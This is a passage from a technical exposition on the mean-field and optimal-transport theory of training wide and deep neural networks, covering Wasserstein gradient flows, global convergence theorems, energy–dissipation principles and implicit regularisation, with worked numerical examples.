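$$W_2^2(\mu_0,\mu_T)\;\le\;\frac1m\sum_i|u_i(T)-u_i(0)|^2\;\le\;T\int_0^T\!\!\int|v_t|^2\,d\mu_t\,dt .$$

The second inequality is the usual comparison with straight paths at constant speed.

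If each neuron has a single weight and the velocity field is smooth, the first inequality is an equality. Neurons on a line that follow the same velocity field cannot overtake each other, so they stay in order, and matching in order is optimal. Neurons with two or more weights can move around each other. For example, suppose a standard Gaussian cloud in the plane is stretched by a factor of 2 along the first axis and then by a factor of 2 along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$. Gradient velocity fields produce both stretches, so at each instant the neurons move with the least kinetic energy that gives the same change in their distribution. But the combined map contains a slight rotation, so the mean squared displacement is 5.5, while $W_2^2$ is about 5.44.

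### Proximal steps in the space of distributions

The same flow can be built without velocities. From a distribution $\mu_k$ and a step size $\tau$, choose

$$\mu_{k+1}=\arg\min_\nu\Big\{F(\nu)+\frac{1}{2\tau}W_2^2(\mu_k,\nu)\Big\}.$$

Repeating this proximal step gives the JKO scheme, named after Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto. Peyré notes that when the distribution is a single particle at $x_k$ with loss $h$, the step becomes $x_{k+1}=x_k-\tau\nabla h(x_{k+1})$, which is gradient descent with the gradient taken at the new point. For $h(x)=\frac12x^2$ and $\tau=0.1$, one step from 1 gives 0.909, compared with 0.900 for ordinary gradient descent and 0.905 for gradient flow.

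In general, mass that the optimal coupling moves from $x$ to $y$ satisfies

$$\frac{y-x}{\tau}=-\nabla F'(\mu_{k+1})(y).$$

As $\tau\to0$, the left-hand side becomes the velocity, and the scheme converges to the continuity equation under suitable conditions. The construction also works for functions other than a training loss. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto showed that it gives the heat equation when $F$ is the negative entropy.

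Each step balances a lower loss against a shorter transport distance from the previous distribution, not the initial one, so the whole run need not end near its start. For example, a flow of this kind ended at the rank-1 matrix whose squared distance from the origin was about 50 times that of the nearest fit.

### The global convergence theorem

A flow can stop before it reaches the lowest loss. It is stationary when $\nabla F'(\mu)$ vanishes wherever there are neurons, whereas a global minimum also restricts $F'(\mu)$ where there are none. A tanh network with all its weights at zero, for example, never moves. Chizat and Bach proved that the flow ends at a global minimum under five conditions:

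1. The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's outputs, as squared and logistic loss are.
2. The output of a neuron is a differentiable function of its weights that quadruples when all of them double.
3. The initial distribution is bounded and surrounds the origin, so that every path from some small sphere to some larger one meets it.
4. The functions that arise as first variations satisfy a technical regularity condition.
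5. The flow converges in $W_2$ to some distribution.

They proved a similar theorem for bounded activations such as the sigmoid. Here every output weight can start at zero, provided the initial hidden weights cover their whole space. Under both theorems, the loss of finite networks approaches the minimum as width and training time go to infinity, in either order.

The second condition is meant for ReLU, but ReLU's derivative jumps at zero. Chizat and Bach avoided this by fixing the output signs and replacing each hidden weight by its signed square. Later work cited by Peyré treats ordinary ReLU networks.

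Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, give a short version of the argument. The first variation has the form $w\,g(\theta)$, and the output weight obeys $dw/dt=-g(\theta)$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{w^2}{2}=-w\,g(\theta).$$

If $\mu$ is not a global minimum, convexity implies that $g$ is not zero everywhere. Some neurons then have $w\,g(\theta)\le-\eta$ for a positive $\eta$. Suppose the distribution converges to $\mu$ and a fraction $p$ of the neurons stays in this region. The mean of $w^2$ must then grow at least as fast as $2\eta pt$, which contradicts convergence in $W_2$ because that keeps the mean bounded. Showing that the neurons stay in the region is the difficult part, and it requires the conditions on the activation. The initial distribution must be spread out so that $p$ is not zero.

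A finite network may have no neuron in the right place for training to reach a global minimum. In one of Chizat and Bach's experiments, a network of four ReLU neurons generated the labels. Training found a global minimum with 10 and with 100 neurons, but not with 5. On several other synthetic problems, a slight excess of neurons was enough to find one.

Petit and colleagues corrected the proof for bounded activations, adding an assumption to do so. They also extended the theorem to GELU and SiLU (smooth relatives of ReLU), to networks with several outputs and to a single layer of attention, the operation by which transformers combine tokens. Their results allow Gaussian initial weights, which are common in practice but violate the bounded-start condition. One version of the GELU and SiLU result requires the inputs to have a continuous density, so it does not cover a finite training set. Another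 covers finite data if a function derived from the residuals has a non-degenerate local maximum. All these results still assume that the flow converges.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem does not determine which global minimum training reaches. Global minima can differ even when they compute the same function. If every tanh neuron has $\theta=1$ and $w=1$, the network computes $\tanh x$. It still does if half the neurons have $w=101$ and the other half $w=-99$, with $\theta=1$ throughout. A random sample of 100 neurons from the first distribution reproduces the function exactly, but the average output weight of a sample from the second has a standard deviation of 10. *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (2026) raises this objection to mean-field results and notes that recent work controls the choice with an explicit penalty.

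### Scaling and finite width

The factor $1/m$ in front of the sum puts a network in this limit, while $1/\sqrt m$ leads to the kernel regime. With ReLU, the size of the initial weights can replace the factor, because dividing all of a neuron's weights by $\sqrt m$ divides its output by $m$. If a network has no factor in front of the sum and the weights in both layers start at size $1/\sqrt m$, it therefore follows the mean-field equations under ordinary gradient flow, with no change of time unit. If only the output weights start at that size and the hidden weights start at size 1, the network approaches the kernel regime as it widens.

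*Gaussian mixture layers for neural networks* (2025) points out that a finite network also follows a $W_2$ gradient flow, starting from $m$ points instead of a continuous distribution. The transport description of training therefore holds at finite width, but the convergence theorem requires infinite width, so it matters how closely a finite network follows the infinite one.

If we draw the $m$ initial neurons at random, the squared difference between the two networks' outputs starts at about $1/m$. The standard bound on this difference grows to about $e^{Lt}/m$ by time $t$, where $L$ measures how sharply the velocity varies. If $L=1$ and we ignore constants, we would need about 2.2 million neurons to guarantee a squared difference of at most 0.01 at time 10.

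Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, removed the exponential for some problems in which a network learns to imitate a few "teacher" neurons. They assume that the loss landscape is strongly convex for a neuron close to a teacher, and that disturbing one neuron has little average effect on the others. The number of neurons needed then grows only polynomially with the input dimension $d$ and the training time. For example, when the target depends on a single direction in the input and has difficulty exponent $k\ge4$, training takes a time of order $d^{k/2}$, and a width of $d$ raised to a power proportional to $k$ is enough.

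Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained a bound that holds at all times. They require the square root of the infinite network's excess loss, summed over training, to grow no faster than $\log d$. If the loss falls as $t^{-c}$, this sum is finite only for $c>2$. The squared error is then at most a polynomial in $d$ times $m^{-\min(1,c/6)}$. For example, $c=3$ gives $m^{-1/2}$, so making the network 100 times wider reduces the bound tenfold. The analysis also covers finite training sets and finite step sizes. In their synthetic experiments, the loss often fell fast enough when the target was a sufficiently smooth distribution of neurons.

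### Deep residual networks

In a residual network, each layer adds a small correction to its input. If we let depth run continuously from $s=0$ to $s=1$ and give every layer its own distribution of neurons $\mu(\cdot|s)$, the representation of an input changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{ds}=\int\Phi(u;x)\,d\mu(u|s).$$

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, measure the distance between two such networks by

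$$d^2(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1W_2^2\big(\mu(\cdot|s),\nu(\cdot|s)\big)\,ds .$$

This is conditional optimal transport, in which a coupling may match neurons only within the same layer. Ordinary $W_2$ on pairs of depth and weight also allows matches across layers, so it is never larger than $d$.

The difference can be large. Suppose the layers of one network alternate between all weights at $+1$ and all weights at $-1$, while every layer of another has half its weights at $+1$ and half at $-1$. If there are many alternations, ordinary $W_2$ is close to zero, because each weight has a match in a nearby layer. The conditional distance is $\sqrt2$, because in every layer half the mass has to move a distance of 2.

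Gradient descent never moves a neuron to another layer, so the conditional distance is the right one for ordinary training. Barboni and colleagues proved that the training flow is steepest descent for $d$ and satisfies a continuity equation with zero velocity in the depth direction. Earlier, in *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2020) used the ordinary $W_2$ flow, in which layers can exchange places. They showed that every local minimum of their model is global, and used the flow to derive a training method that reorders the layers.

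Barboni and colleagues prove convergence from a low initial loss, without assuming in advance that the flow converges. Near suitable initialisations, they show that the squared slope is at least $c$ times the loss, for some constant $c>0$. The loss then falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$, and the path length is at most $2\sqrt{L_0/c}$, where $L_0$ is the initial loss. If $L_0$ is small enough, training cannot leave the region where the inequality holds, so it reaches a global minimum. The layers need only a finite number of neurons. From a general start, the weights might diverge to infinity, and Peyré lists global convergence as an open problem.

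*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) shows that training approaches the infinite model as the number of layers $L$ grows, for any number $M$ of hidden neurons per layer. The error is a term of order $1/L$ plus a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt{ML}$. A network with 1,000 layers of one neuron has the same order of sampling error as one with 10 layers of 100 neurons, because neurons in neighbouring layers act almost like neurons in the same layer.

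## Gradient flow as a least-cost path

The JKO scheme minimises a cost at each step. Gradient flow also exactly minimises a cost over the whole path. This cost is the Benamou–Brenier energy plus two terms, one of which limits what we can infer from the cost about where training ends.

### Completing the square

Take any path $\theta(t)$ that starts at $\theta_0$ and runs until time $T$, and write $\dot\theta$ for its velocity. Expanding a square gives

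$$\tfrac12|\dot\theta|^2+\tfrac12|\nabla L|^2=\tfrac12|\dot\theta+\nabla L|^2-\dot\theta\cdot\nabla L .$$

The last term, with its minus sign, is the rate at which the loss falls along the path, so its integral is $L(\theta_0)-L(\theta(T))$. Integrating and moving the final loss to the left gives

$$\int_0^T\Big(\tfrac12|\dot\theta|^2+\tfrac12|\nabla L|^2\Big)dt+L(\theta(T))=L(\theta_0)+\tfrac12\int_0^T|\dot\theta+\nabla L|^2\,dt .$$

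The right-hand side is at least $L(\theta_0)$, with equality only if $\dot\theta=-\nabla L$ at every moment. So among all paths from $\theta_0$, wherever they end, gradient flow minimises the final loss plus the time integral of half the sum of the squared speed and squared slope.

For $L=\theta^2/2$ with $\theta(0)=1$, gradient flow is $\theta(t)=e^{-t}$ and reaches $\tfrac12$ at $T=\ln2$. The table compares it with two other paths of the same duration.

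| Path | Speed term | Slope term | Final loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1250 | 0.5000 |
| Constant speed from 1 to ½ | 0.1803 | 0.2022 | 0.1250 | 0.5075 |
| Staying at 1 | 0 | 0.3466 | 0.5000 | 0.8466 |

The path at constant speed spends less on motion but loses more by lingering where the slope is steep. Along gradient flow the two terms are always equal, and each accounts for half of the fall in the loss:

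$$L(\theta_0)-L(\theta(T))=\int_0^T|\dot\theta|^2dt=\int_0^T|\nabla L|^2dt .$$

This is the energy–dissipation identity.

Without the final loss, the principle would not single out gradient descent. The paths that make the integral stationary satisfy $\ddot\theta=\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$, which in the example is $\ddot\theta=\theta$. Its solutions combine $e^{-t}$ with $e^{t}$, the flow that climbs the loss, and including the final loss eliminates the $e^{t}$ term. By completing the square with either sign, Pehle and Slotine (2026) show in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems* that the integral is at least the difference in loss between the two ends of the path, with equality only for gradient descent or gradient ascent.

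Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2025), in *Gradient Flows as Optimal Controlled Evolutions*, prove the version with the final loss and call it "apparently new". They add variants for Newton's method and SGD, and one for the relative entropy in the space of distributions. The ideas behind the result are older. Pehle and Slotine trace the action to Edward Witten's work on supersymmetric quantum mechanics. Rossi, Savaré and colleagues (2018), in *Weighted Energy-Dissipation principle for gradient flows in metric spaces*, trace the underlying theory to Ennio De Giorgi and his co-workers, who used the balance between speed, slope and loss to define steepest descent.

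### The same identity for distributions

For a distribution of neurons, the squared slope is the mean squared length of the velocity that training would give them:

$$G(\mu)^2=\int|\nabla F'(\mu)|^2\,d\mu .$$

The algebra carries over, with the speed of $\mu_t$ in $W_2$ in place of $|\dot\theta|$. The same algebra also defines gradient flow in spaces where the usual definition fails. Santambrogio (2016) points out in *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows* that neither side of $\dot x=-\nabla F(x)$ is defined in a space that has only distances. Speed can still be defined as distance per unit time, and slope as the greatest rate at which the loss can fall per unit distance.

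Domínguez Corella (2026), in *Metric gradient flows and variational principles*, calls a curve a gradient flow if, between any two times, the loss falls by at least the integral of half the squared speed plus half the squared slope. The loss cannot fall by more than this integral, because its rate of decrease is at most speed times slope, which is at most the average of their squares. The two are therefore equal, and speed equals slope at almost every moment. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves that this definition agrees with the continuity equation for transformers with infinitely many, infinitely wide layers, under the conditional transport distance, which matches neurons only within a layer.

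The identity limits how far training can go. Since the kinetic energy equals the fall in the loss,

$$W_2^2(\mu_0,\mu_T)\le T\,\big(F(\mu_0)-F(\mu_T)\big).$$

A run of time $T=10$ that lowers the loss by 1 moves the distribution by at most $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. If the mean squared size of a neuron's weights starts at 1, it ends at no more than $(1+\sqrt{10})^2\approx17.3$. Acciaio and colleagues bound the same quantity by $e^T$ times the sum of the initial mean square and the fall in the loss, which is about 44,000 here.

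### Why the path is not the shortest one

The Benamou–Brenier formula fixes both ends of the path and penalises only speed, so its optimal flow moves every particle in a straight line. Gradient flow has a free end and penalises the slope as well, so it can take a longer path if the extra length lies where the slope is small.

For example, let $L=\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+4\theta_2^2)$ and start at $(1,1)$. Gradient flow reaches the origin along the curve $\theta_2=\theta_1^4$, which has length 1.60, although the straight line has length 1.41. To compare the two fairly under the new cost, we can let each path choose its own pace. Half the squared speed plus half the squared slope is at least their product, with equality when speed equals slope, so the least cost of following a given route is

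$$\int|\dot\theta|\,|\nabla L|\,dt ,$$

the length of the route with each piece weighted by the slope there. The flow's route costs 2.5, exactly the fall in the loss, and the straight line costs 2.92.

*Generative Modeling by Minimizing the Wasserstein-2 Loss* (2024) shows that the flow follows the shortest path, the optimal transport path, in the special case where the loss is half the squared $W_2$ distance to a target distribution. By time $t$ it has covered a fraction $1-e^{-t}$ of that path. Even in this case, its kinetic energy over a given time exceeds the minimum because it slows down as it approaches the target. The result does not apply to training a network, because the training loss depends on the network's outputs and does not specify a target distribution of neurons.

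The slope term also makes it harder to read the action as a preference. Unlike a penalty such as $\|w\|^2$, which is fixed before anyone sees the labels, the action depends on the labels through the gradient of the loss. Its minimum is $L(\theta_0)$ for every loss and every $T$. Chen and colleagues concede that a cost containing the gradient appears "at first sight of limited use", but recommend it for theoretical work, for instance on conserved quantities.

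### Training as a control problem

Acciaio and colleagues restate the principle as an optimal control problem, in which the aim is to steer a system to minimise a running cost. Here the system is the distribution of neurons and the control is their velocity field.

Rossi and colleagues had already minimised a discounted cost over whole paths,

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t/\varepsilon}\Big(\tfrac12|\dot\theta|^2+\tfrac1\varepsilon L(\theta)\Big)dt ,$$

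with no slope term. The minimising path is a gradient flow, but of the value function, which assigns to each point the least cost achievable from there. For $L=\theta^2/2$ the path decays as $e^{-0.618t}$ when $\varepsilon=1$, as $e^{-0.916t}$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and as $e^{-0.990t}$ when $\varepsilon=0.01$. Rossi and colleagues proved, under general conditions, that the minimising paths approach gradient flow of the loss itself as $\varepsilon\to0$.

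Acciaio and colleagues solve the inverse problem. They fix the discount at $e^{-t}$ and look for a running cost whose value function is the training loss $F$. The answer is

$$\ell(\mu)=F(\mu)+\tfrac12G(\mu)^2 ,$$

and the cost of a path is the discounted integral of half its squared speed plus $\ell$. In the one-weight example $\ell=\theta^2$, and the cost of the flow from 1 is $\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\cdot1.5e^{-2t}dt=0.5$, which is the initial loss. They also treat neurons that move with random noise, which adds a term to the running cost.

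The discount is a matter of bookkeeping. If it is $e^{-rt}$ and the running cost is $rF+\tfrac12G^2$, completing the square turns the integrand into

$$\tfrac12e^{-rt}\int|\alpha_t+\nabla F'(\mu_t)|^2d\mu_t-\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{-rt}F(\mu_t)\big),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the velocity field. Gradient flow is optimal for every $r$, including $r=0$, which is the undiscounted principle.

From the control problem they derive a formula for the point at which training stops. Let $E_T(\mu_0,\nu)$ be the least value of $\int_0^T(\tfrac12\,\text{speed}^2+\tfrac12G^2)\,dt$ over paths from $\mu_0$ to $\nu$. Then

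$$F(\mu_0)=\min_\nu\big\{F(\nu)+E_T(\mu_0,\nu)\big\},$$

and the trained distribution $\mu_T$ attains the minimum. This has the form of explicit regularisation, a loss plus a penalty on distance from the start, but the penalty depends on the training data and on the loss.

The results on networks assume one hidden layer in the mean-field limit, a bounded activation with a bounded derivative, and a convex loss per example whose derivative does not change too fast. These conditions exclude ReLU, so Acciaio and colleagues suggest clipping it at a constant. A clipped ReLU still has two corners, so the loss is not differentiable at every distribution, and the equivalence with the control problem assumes that it is.

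They give an example meant to show that without such smoothness a gradient flow can fail to be optimal. The loss is $az+|z|$, where $a>1$ and $z$ is an average over the neurons' weights, and two flows supposedly leave $z=0$ at different speeds and have different costs. The example does not work, because every curve that satisfies the energy–dissipation identity, with the slope that appears in $\ell$, has the same discounted cost, the initial loss. With $a=2$ and $z$ scaled so that a unit of transport changes it by 1, the slope for $z<0$ is 1. The faster curve has speed 3 and lowers the loss at rate 3, but half the squared speed plus half the squared slope is 5, so it is not a gradient flow.

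Acciaio and colleagues also ran experiments on finite networks with ReLU clipped at 5. They generated the data from a network of the same kind with added noise and trained by gradient descent on the full data set. The fall in the loss closely matched the accumulated kinetic energy. The two are equal under gradient flow on any smooth loss, so the match confirms that the steps were small enough to follow the flow. The weights grew only moderately as the loss fell.

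### Stopping after a short time

Without the slope term, $E_T$ would be the least kinetic energy needed to reach $\nu$ in time $T$, which is $W_2^2(\mu_0,\nu)/(2T)$. The endpoint formula would then say that training minimises

$$\Phi_T(\nu)=F(\nu)+\frac{1}{2T}W_2^2(\mu_0,\nu),$$

which is a single JKO step of size $T$ from the initial distribution. Acciaio and colleagues prove that this is approximately true. For some constant $C$ and every $T>0$,

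$$\Phi_T(\mu_T)\le\min_\nu\Phi_T(\nu)+C\,T\,\big[1+m_2(\mu_0)+T F(\mu_0)\big]^2,$$

where $m_2(\mu_0)$ is the mean squared size of the neurons' initial weights. For short training the error is of order $T$.

An error of that order is so large that an untrained network satisfies the theorem's inequality with the same constant as a trained one. The proof first shows that $\Phi_T(\mu_T)\le F(\mu_0)$ and then bounds $F(\mu_0)$ by the right-hand side above. But $F(\mu_0)$ is also the value of $\Phi_T(\mu_0)$, because the untrained network has not moved.

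The case $L=\theta^2/2$ with $\theta_0=1$ shows how much better the true agreement is. At $T=0.1$, gradient flow reaches $\theta=e^{-0.1}\approx0.9048$, where the objective $\tfrac12\theta^2+(\theta-1)^2/(2T)$ is 0.45465. The objective's minimum is 0.45455, at $\theta=1/1.1\approx0.9091$, and its value at the untrained weight is 0.5. The flow's excess over the minimum is about 460 times smaller than the untrained weight's.

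| $T$ | Minimum of the objective | Excess at the flow's end point | Excess at the untrained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49505 | 0.0000001 | 0.00495 |
| 0.1 | 0.45455 | 0.00010 | 0.04545 |
| 1 | 0.25000 | 0.01746 | 0.25000 |

The excess of the untrained weight is of order $T$, and the flow's is of order $T^3$. The flow's order follows from an expansion that holds for any smooth loss. If $g$ and $H$ are the loss's gradient and second-derivative matrix at the start, the flow ends at $\theta_0-Tg+\tfrac12T^2Hg$ and the minimiser of the objective is $\theta_0-Tg+T^2Hg$, up to terms of order $T^3$. These points differ by $\tfrac12T^2Hg$, and the curvature of the objective is about $1/T$, so the flow's excess is about $T^3|Hg|^2/8$. The same estimate holds for a finite network with a smooth activation and distinct neurons, because over a short enough time the cheapest transport plan matches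 each neuron with itself.

A bound that does separate the two networks follows from the identity. Since $W_2^2(\mu_0,\mu_T)\le T(F(\mu_0)-F(\mu_T))$,

$$\Phi_T(\mu_T)\le\tfrac12\big(F(\mu_0)+F(\mu_T)\big).$$

In the example at $T=0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.45468, which is 0.00003 above the true value. The bound holds for any $T$ and needs no constant, but it gives no estimate of how close $\mu_T$ is to the minimiser.

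In their second experiment, Acciaio and colleagues tested the theorem directly by comparing, for several short times, how far the neurons moved under gradient descent with how far they moved to reach an approximate minimiser of the penalised loss. The two distances were close. Acciaio and colleagues used each neuron's own displacement in place of $W_2$ and called the evidence "supportive rather than definitive". The expansion above predicts this agreement for any smooth loss, since both points are at $\theta_0-Tg$ to first order, so the experiment is not evidence about wide networks in particular.

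The penalty $1/T$ is no longer correct when training runs longer. In linear regression, the exact penalty for early stopping is $s/(e^{sT}-1)$ in a direction with eigenvalue $s$. Here $s=1$, so the exact penalty is 9.51 at $T=0.1$ and 0.58 at $T=1$, compared with 10 and 1 from $1/T$.

### Training for infinite time

Acciaio and colleagues then ask whether the preference survives if training never stops. Their theorem uses a distance that weights each piece of a path by the slope,

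$$d_G(\mu,\nu)=\inf\int_0^1\text{speed}\times G(\mu_t)\,dt ,$$

where the infimum runs over paths from $\mu$ to $\nu$. If the flow converges in $W_2$ to a distribution $\mu_\infty$ with the smallest possible loss, then $\mu_\infty$ also has the smallest $d_G(\mu_0,\nu)$ among all distributions $\nu$ with that loss.

Both conditions are assumptions. To support the second, they cite Chizat and Bach's theorem for neurons whose output quadruples when their weights double. Neurons with a bounded activation, which they assume, do not have this property, so the theorem does not apply. Chizat and Bach's separate theorem for bounded activations might support the condition instead.

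The proof assumes that the smallest loss is zero. Along any path, the loss falls no faster than the path's speed times the slope of the loss, so every path from $\mu_0$ to a distribution with zero loss has a cost of at least $F(\mu_0)$. The cost of gradient flow is exactly $F(\mu_0)$, because its speed equals the slope and their product integrates to the fall in the loss. Hence $d_G(\mu_0,\mu_\infty)=F(\mu_0)$, and no distribution with zero loss is closer to $\mu_0$.

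However, many other solutions are equally close to $\mu_0$. The residuals are all zero at zero loss, so the slope is zero too, and moving along a zero-loss path adds nothing to the distance. Any solution that such a path connects to $\mu_\infty$ is therefore also at distance $F(\mu_0)$. The theorem shows that $\mu_\infty$ minimises $d_G$ but does not distinguish it from the other minimisers.

The first example in which the training method mattered shows this. With the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+2w_2-5)^2$ and a start at $(0,0)$, the initial loss is 12.5 and gradient flow ends at $(1,2)$. The slope is zero along the whole line of perfect fits, so moving from there to $(5,0)$ or $(0,2.5)$ adds nothing to the slope-weighted distance from the start, which is 12.5 for all three points. The three fits predict differently for new inputs, but this distance doesn't distinguish between them, whereas the nearest-fit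 rule selects $(1,2)$.

The product model $\theta_1\theta_2x$, with input and target 1, behaves the same way. The loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$ and the slope is $|1-\theta_1\theta_2|\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2}$, which is zero everywhere on the curve $\theta_1\theta_2=1$. At the starting point $(1.5,0)$, the loss is 0.5.

| Point on the curve | Ordinary distance from (1.5, 0) | Slope-weighted distance |
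|---|---|---|
| (1.622, 0.617), where the flow ends | 0.629 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.118 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0.1) | 8.501 | 0.5 |

The curve has a second branch, where both weights are negative, and $d_G$ does separate the two branches. One route to $(-1,-1)$ goes down to the first branch, along it to $(1,1)$, up the diagonal to the saddle at the origin and down the other side, at a cost of $0.5+0+0.5+0.5=1.5$. Every route there costs more than 0.5, because it must cross the line $\theta_1=0$, where the loss is 0.5. The descent from that line costs at least 0.5, and getting to the line adds to the cost.

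All the points on the curve compute the same function, $x$, so the tie doesn't affect this model's predictions. For a wide network, the effect depends on whether zero-loss paths also connect solutions that compute different functions.

### Joining any two interpolating distributions

In the mean-field limit they always do. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two distributions of neurons that fit the training data exactly, with finite mean squared weights. Five moves turn $\mu$ into $\nu$ without changing any output on the training inputs:

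1. Split the mass of $\mu$ into two identical halves. Gradually double the output weights in the first half and shrink those in the second half to zero.
2. The second half now contributes nothing, whatever its hidden weights are. Move them until they are distributed like the hidden weights of $\nu$.
3. Shrink the output weights of the first half to zero while raising those of the second half from zero to twice their values in $\nu$.
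4. The first half is now idle. Move its hidden weights to match $\nu$ as well.
5. Share the output weights equally between the halves, which gives $\nu$.

In the first and last moves, the change in one half's output cancels the change in the other's at every input. During the third move, when a fraction $s$ of the handover is complete, the network computes $(1-s)f_\mu+sf_\nu$. Both functions equal the targets on the training inputs, so the mixture does too. The path has finite length and the slope is zero along all of it, so $d_G(\mu,\nu)=0$.

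The path is for tanh neurons with output weight $w$ and hidden weight $a$, trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1. Every neuron has $a=1$ in $\mu$ and $a=2$ in $\nu$.

| After move | First half $(w,a)$ | Second half $(w,a)$ | Output at 1 | Output at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.313, 1) | (1.313, 1) | 1 | 0.607 |
| 1 | (2.626, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.607 |
| 2 | (2.626, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.607 |
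| 3 | (0, 1) | (2.075, 2) | 1 | 0.790 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | (2.075, 2) | 1 | 0.790 |
| 5 | (1.037, 2) | (1.037, 2) | 1 | 0.790 |

The prediction for the new input 0.5 changes during the third move while the training loss stays at zero. So if gradient flow converges to a perfect fit, *every* interpolating distribution is at the same slope-weighted distance $F(\mu_0)$ from the start. Minimising $d_G$ over the global minima excludes none of them, even those that predict badly.

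This construction is not in the paper, whose submission history lists a single version, dated 21 March 2026. Acciaio and colleagues call $d_G$ a pseudo-distance, meaning that two different distributions can be at distance zero, but they title the theorem "Nonvanishing selection" and do not discuss ties among solutions. They acknowledge that the regulariser is hard to interpret because it depends on the loss and the data. They also suggest, heuristically, that low kinetic energy makes a network less sensitive to individual examples, and the tie does not affect this argument.

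The construction splits a neuron's mass, which a network of fixed width is not free to do. A finite network can follow the same path if it has spare neurons, for instance if each solution consists of identical pairs. With few neurons, the perfect fits may form separate pieces, and $d_G$ can then distinguish them, as it does for the two branches of $\theta_1\theta_2=1$.

### What finite time adds

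The tie appears only in the infinite-time limit that defines $d_G$. Over a finite time $T$, moving a distance $D$ along the zero-loss set takes at least $D^2/(2T)$ of kinetic energy. In the two-weight linear example, the line of perfect fits is perpendicular to the gradient, so the cost of moving along it adds to the cost of reaching it. The squared distance between $(1,2)$ and $(5,0)$ is 20, so reaching $(5,0)$ costs exactly $20/(2T)=10/T$ more than reaching $(1,2)$. The ranking is therefore right at every finite $T$, but the difference shrinks from 1 at $T=10$ to 0.01 at $T=1000$, compared with a total of about 12.5.

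Because $D$ is the distance from the flow's end point, this ranking shows only that the end point is the closest point to itself. For a linear model, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the perfect fit closest to the end point, $(1,2)$, is also the one closest to the start, $(0,0)$. This argument fails on a curved set of solutions such as $\theta_1\theta_2=1$, where the flow need not end at the fit nearest the start.

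Dropping the slope weight therefore breaks the tie between solutions, but the closest one can then differ from the one gradient flow reaches. Whittle and colleagues avoid this by measuring plain length only along a surface of points from which gradient flow would reach the same solution. Their distance favours the right solution by construction, but defining the surface requires knowing where the flow ends.

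## Distance from the initial weights as the penalty

In the mean-field limit, the slope-weighted distance puts every perfect fit equally far from the start, so it can't explain why training ends at a particular one. Plain distance from the initial weights differs between the fits, and in a linear model gradient descent reaches the closest one. Two proposals extend this rule to networks that learn features. One measures distance in $W_2$ between distributions of neurons, and the other along a curved surface in the space of weights.

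### A linear model with random weights

For a linear model whose weights are random, $W_2$ distance from the start gives exactly the right answer. Let the weights be $w=\mu+S\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and train the mean $\mu$ and the matrix $S$ on the expected squared error,

$$\mathbb E\|Xw-y\|^2=\|X\mu-y\|^2+\|XS\|_F^2 .$$

The expected error is zero only if every draw of $w$ fits the data. The gradients with respect to $\mu$ and $S$ are proportional to $X^\top(X\mu-y)$ and $X^\top XS$, so each draw moves in the direction $-X^\top(Xw-y)$. This is gradient flow for a single linear model, and it takes each draw to its nearest perfect fit. Any other map from the initial distribution to a distribution of perfect fits must move each draw at least as far. The trained distribution is therefore the closest in $W_2$ to the initial one among all distributions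 that fit the data.

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) proves this property for Gaussian distributions trained by gradient descent or SGD. In the example with input $(1,2)$ and target 5, if the weights start as a standard Gaussian, training moves the mean to $(1,2)$ and removes the variance along that direction. The squared $W_2$ distance between the initial and trained distributions is 6, of which 5 comes from the shift in the mean and 1 from the lost variance.

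### The scaling path

For networks with one hidden layer, Neumayer, Chizat and Unser (2023), in *On the Effect of Initialization*, add the distance from the start to the loss as an explicit penalty. Let $\mu_0$ be the initial distribution of neurons and $\mu_0^\alpha$ the same distribution with every weight multiplied by $\alpha$. They minimise

$$\sum_k \ell\big(f_\mu(x_k),y_k\big)+\lambda(1+\alpha^2)\,W_2^2(\mu,\mu_0^\alpha),$$

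where $\ell$ is a convex loss and $f_\mu$ is, as before, the average of the neurons' outputs $\Phi(u;x)$. The scaling path is the family of solutions as $\alpha$ runs from zero to infinity. As $\lambda$ goes to zero under squared error, the solution becomes the perfect fit closest to the scaled start.

Different distributions of neurons can compute the same function, so the penalty on distributions induces a complexity for functions:

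$$N(f,\mu_0)=\inf_\mu\big\{W_2^2(\mu,\mu_0): f_\mu=f\big\}.$$

The complexity $N$ is the smallest squared distance that the neurons have to move for the network to compute $f$. Replacing $\mu_0$ with another initial distribution at $W_2$ distance $\delta$ changes $\sqrt N$ by at most $\delta$. Two random draws of the initial neurons that are close in $W_2$ therefore give similar complexities.

The analysis requires a neuron's output to quadruple when all its weights double, as a ReLU neuron's does. It follows that

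$$N(f,\mu_0^\alpha)=\alpha^2\,N(f/\alpha^2,\mu_0).$$

Starting with weights ten times larger is therefore like fitting targets a hundred times smaller. The neurons then have to move very little relative to their size, which is why a large initialisation leads to the kernel regime.

### Transport that creates and destroys mass

A neuron of length $r$ pointing in direction $\omega$ contributes $r^2\Phi(\omega;x)$, so a fraction $p$ of the neurons at length $r$ has the same effect as a mass $pr^2$ at length 1. We can therefore record only how much squared length points in each direction. This gives a distribution of mass on the unit sphere whose total is the mean squared length of the neurons. The total can change during training, whereas ordinary optimal transport requires the two distributions to have equal mass.

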